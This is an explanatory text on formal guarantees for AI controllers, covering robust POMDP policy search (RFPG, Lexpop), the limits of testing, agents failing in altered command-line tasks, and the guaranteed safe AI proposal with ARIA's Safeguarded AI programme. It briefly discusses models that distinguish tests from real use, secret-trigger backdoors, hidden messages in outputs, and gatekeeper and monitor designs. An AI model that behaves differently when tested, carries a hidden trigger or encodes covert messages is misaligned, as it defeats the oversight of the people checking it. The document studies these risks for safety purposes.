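Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, use this kind of check during the search itself. Their hidden-model POMDPs are essentially the multi-environment POMDPs described earlier. Their algorithm, RFPG, repeats two steps:

1. It finds the environment where the current controller does worst.
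2. It makes ten small changes to the controller's probabilities, each in the direction that most improves its result in that environment.

Improving the controller in one environment can make it worse in another, so its worst-case value may fall from one round to the next. RFPG keeps the best controller it has found. That controller may not be the best possible one, but the check has established its worst-case value.

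Checking every environment separately in each round would be slow for a large set. RFPG therefore groups environments where an action has the same effect from a given state, and a verification tool called PAYNT uses these groups to find the worst environment without checking each one.

In one example, an agent on a grid has to reach an exit without hitting an obstacle, which is in a different place in each of three environments. The agent can't see its own position, but it can detect whether the obstacle is in its row. A wind sometimes blows it south. A controller designed for one environment hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes that has at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three environments. This controller moves the agent north at least twice to allow for the wind.

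Galesloot and colleagues then tested RFPG on six larger problems. The existing methods they compared it with couldn't handle the full sets, so each computed a policy from ten sampled environments. The researchers also ran RFPG on the same samples. The table gives each policy's worst-case value over the full set, relative to that of RFPG trained on the full set. A number below 1 means a worse result.

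| Problem | Environments | Best existing method, ten environments | RFPG, ten environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

In Rover and the larger obstacle problem, most of RFPG's advantage came from using the full set of environments, since it did only slightly better than the existing methods when given the same ten. In DPM, the algorithm itself mattered more. In Avoid, RFPG did better with ten environments than with all 1,600, perhaps because each round was faster and every method had only an hour.

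All of these problems are simulations with discrete states. Galesloot notes in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) that real-world use will also require handling continuous quantities.

### Extracting a controller from a neural network

RFPG's calculations involve every state of the model, so they are slow for large models. Deep reinforcement learning requires only simulated runs, but it produces a neural network whose memory is a list of real numbers. That memory can take infinitely many values, so there is no finite Markov chain to solve, and the designer can only estimate the policy's value by running it many times.

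Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* by extracting a small controller from the trained network. Their tool, Lexpop, records which actions the network takes after which observations and builds a controller that imitates the network. One extraction method merges histories after which the network behaved similarly. The other trains a second network whose memory has a fixed number of nodes. Lexpop then finds the environment where the extracted controller does worst, adds it to the training environments and trains the original network further.

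The next table compares the worst-case values of the controllers that RFPG and Lexpop's second extraction method produced after an hour of computation. Higher values are better, and each is an average over the middle half of ten runs.

| Problem | States | Environments | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
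| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

RFPG did better on the two smallest models and much worse on some of the largest. In the drone and moving-obstacle problems, the researchers had to limit RFPG to a single memory node because it couldn't finish its first round otherwise.

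Extraction usually lowers performance somewhat. The loss was often small when there was only one environment. In one drone problem with 520,000 states, the network reached its target in about 61 per cent of simulated runs, and the extracted controller had a success probability of 58 per cent. The loss was larger for some sets of environments, and in the large version of Avoid it grew as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues traced this to the controller's limited memory, because a version of the second network without that limit performed about as well as the original.

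The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller, so a designer who chooses the network because it scores higher in simulations does not get the guarantee.

### What tests alone can show

For many AI systems, nobody has a complete model of the environments or a controller small enough to check, so developers rely on tests. A test shows only what a policy does after the observation histories that occur in it. If two policies act the same way after those histories, they get the same test results, even if they act completely differently after others.

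Tests can support a statistical claim about similar situations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The developer would need about three million miles without a failure for 95 per cent confidence. The conditions can also change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

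More tests of the same kind don't help if the policy can tell a test from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models increasingly can. An assessor can try to make tests look exactly like real use, so that the policy has to act the same way in both, but this is hard to do for every situation that matters. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only after a secret trigger, which Dalrymple and colleagues point out can be cryptographically hard to find.

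### Familiar tasks in altered environments

Even without such a trigger, a policy that succeeds in one environment may fail when a detail changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), using language models that carry out tasks through a computer's command line.

The researchers began with tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and looked for assumptions behind its solutions. For example, a solution might save a file in a certain folder, which works only if the agent has permission to write there. An automated pipeline then changed the environment to make the assumption false, leaving the instructions and grading unchanged. It kept an altered task only if the original reference solution now failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 still solved the task in at least one attempt. The agents weren't told about the change.

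Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each. Their average success rate fell from 84.1 per cent on the original tasks to 53.4 per cent on the altered ones in the first of three sets, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent in the second, and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent in the third. Success on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well a model would adapt. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5 per cent of the original tasks and 61.9 per cent of the altered ones, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7 per cent and 74.7 per cent.

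These failures differ from the one at the two doors, because every altered task had a solution that an agent could find. When the instructions for the first set described the change, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average. Noticing the change often wasn't enough. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized it in about 80 per cent of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent.

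Training on altered environments helped. After training on 8,000 ordinary tasks, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, solved 11.1 per cent of the altered tasks in the first set. When altered tasks made up half of the training, it solved between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent, with about the same success on the original tasks.

Singh and colleagues deliberately chose changes that broke a working solution, so their figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also caution that they didn't test several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended deployment.

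### The gap between the model and the world

A formal check covers every history that can arise in the model, including those that no tester thought of. But the model may be wrong about the world. Suppose that a policy provably meets its goal for n steps in the model, and that the chance of the model being wrong at any step is at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the policy should meet its goal in the real world with probability at least

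(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The formula is useful only if someone can estimate ε, which is difficult when the most likely error is an environment that nobody thought to include.

A designer can protect against some errors by making the model less specific. Formally, a model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, even if it leaves a lot open. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is much easier to get right than the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and checking the policy against each of them. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses leave parts of the environment open for the same reason. However, adding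 possibilities to any set of environments can leave the agent without a winning strategy.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to give quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
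- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. The world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a causal model that experts have fully audited, or an abstraction proved to follow from the laws of physics. The verifier might just run standard tests, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee requires at least a known limit on how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

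Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is also extremely sceptical that such methods will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

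The proposal's defenders largely accept the point about large networks. Steve Omohundro, one of its co-authors, replies in the comments on Ammann's essay that nobody needs to verify the network itself, as long as it submits a proof with each proposed action. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This relies on the same difference between finding and checking, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check.

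An output that meets the specification could still contain a hidden message. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the output is the only correct answer. The AI system could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which limits it to one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good answer, so she suggests a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice of answer can carry.

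She answers the objection about world models by saying that a sound model is enough, even if it isn't exact. While the system is running, a monitor can check whether the model allows what happens, and switch to a simple backup controller if it doesn't. The designer then only has to prove that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover, which may require looking only a few steps ahead.

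The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and the monitor checks whether it is. Monitoring therefore seems useful even when the guarantee is real, although one sceptic replied to Ammann that it would be pointless. But the monitor has to detect the error while the backup can still recover.

A stronger objection in the same comment is that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the risks of much more general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann does say that the approach suits problems such as managing electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or tasks that depend on what particular individuals do. She hopes that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems. They would still leave out some of the systems that most worry people, and another commenter asks how anyone could write a sound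 model of human psychology.

In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting the approach into practice with a £59 million programme, which began in 2024 and has since narrowed in some ways. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he dropped a plan to fund a specialist machine-learning team because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. The programme moved the £18 million meant for that team to tools for modelling and verification, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

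The programme now puts cybersecurity first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and instead invited teams to build verified security-critical software or try to break it. There is good evidence that verification can work here. An earlier American programme used formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, in real systems such as a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. Verification has had limited use because of the human labour it requires, but AI agents may now be able to do much of that work. Success with software still wouldn't show that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI system acting in society.

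### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Anyone assessing a claimed guarantee can start with five questions. The controller for the grid with three possible obstacle positions illustrates some example answers.

- Which environments does it cover? The grid guarantee covers three obstacle positions and a wind of known strength. The assessor should ask how the designer chose the set, and whether the true environment could lie outside it.
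- What does the policy observe? The controller learns whether there is an obstacle in its row, and the model assumes that this reading is always right. If the real sensor sometimes fails, the set should include those failures.
- What exactly is the goal? The grid model penalizes hitting the obstacle and says nothing about, for example, how much energy the agent uses. If the designer wrote down a proxy goal, the proof is about the proxy.
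- How certain is the result? The chance of hitting the obstacle is at most 2 per cent in each of the three environments. An average of 2 per cent across them would be weaker, because it would allow a 6 per cent chance in one. An estimate from simulations would also be weaker than a calculated bound.
- What happens outside the set? If the obstacle is in a fourth position, the controller keeps choosing actions and gives no warning. The assessor should find out whether anything would detect the problem, and whether there would still be time to stop safely.
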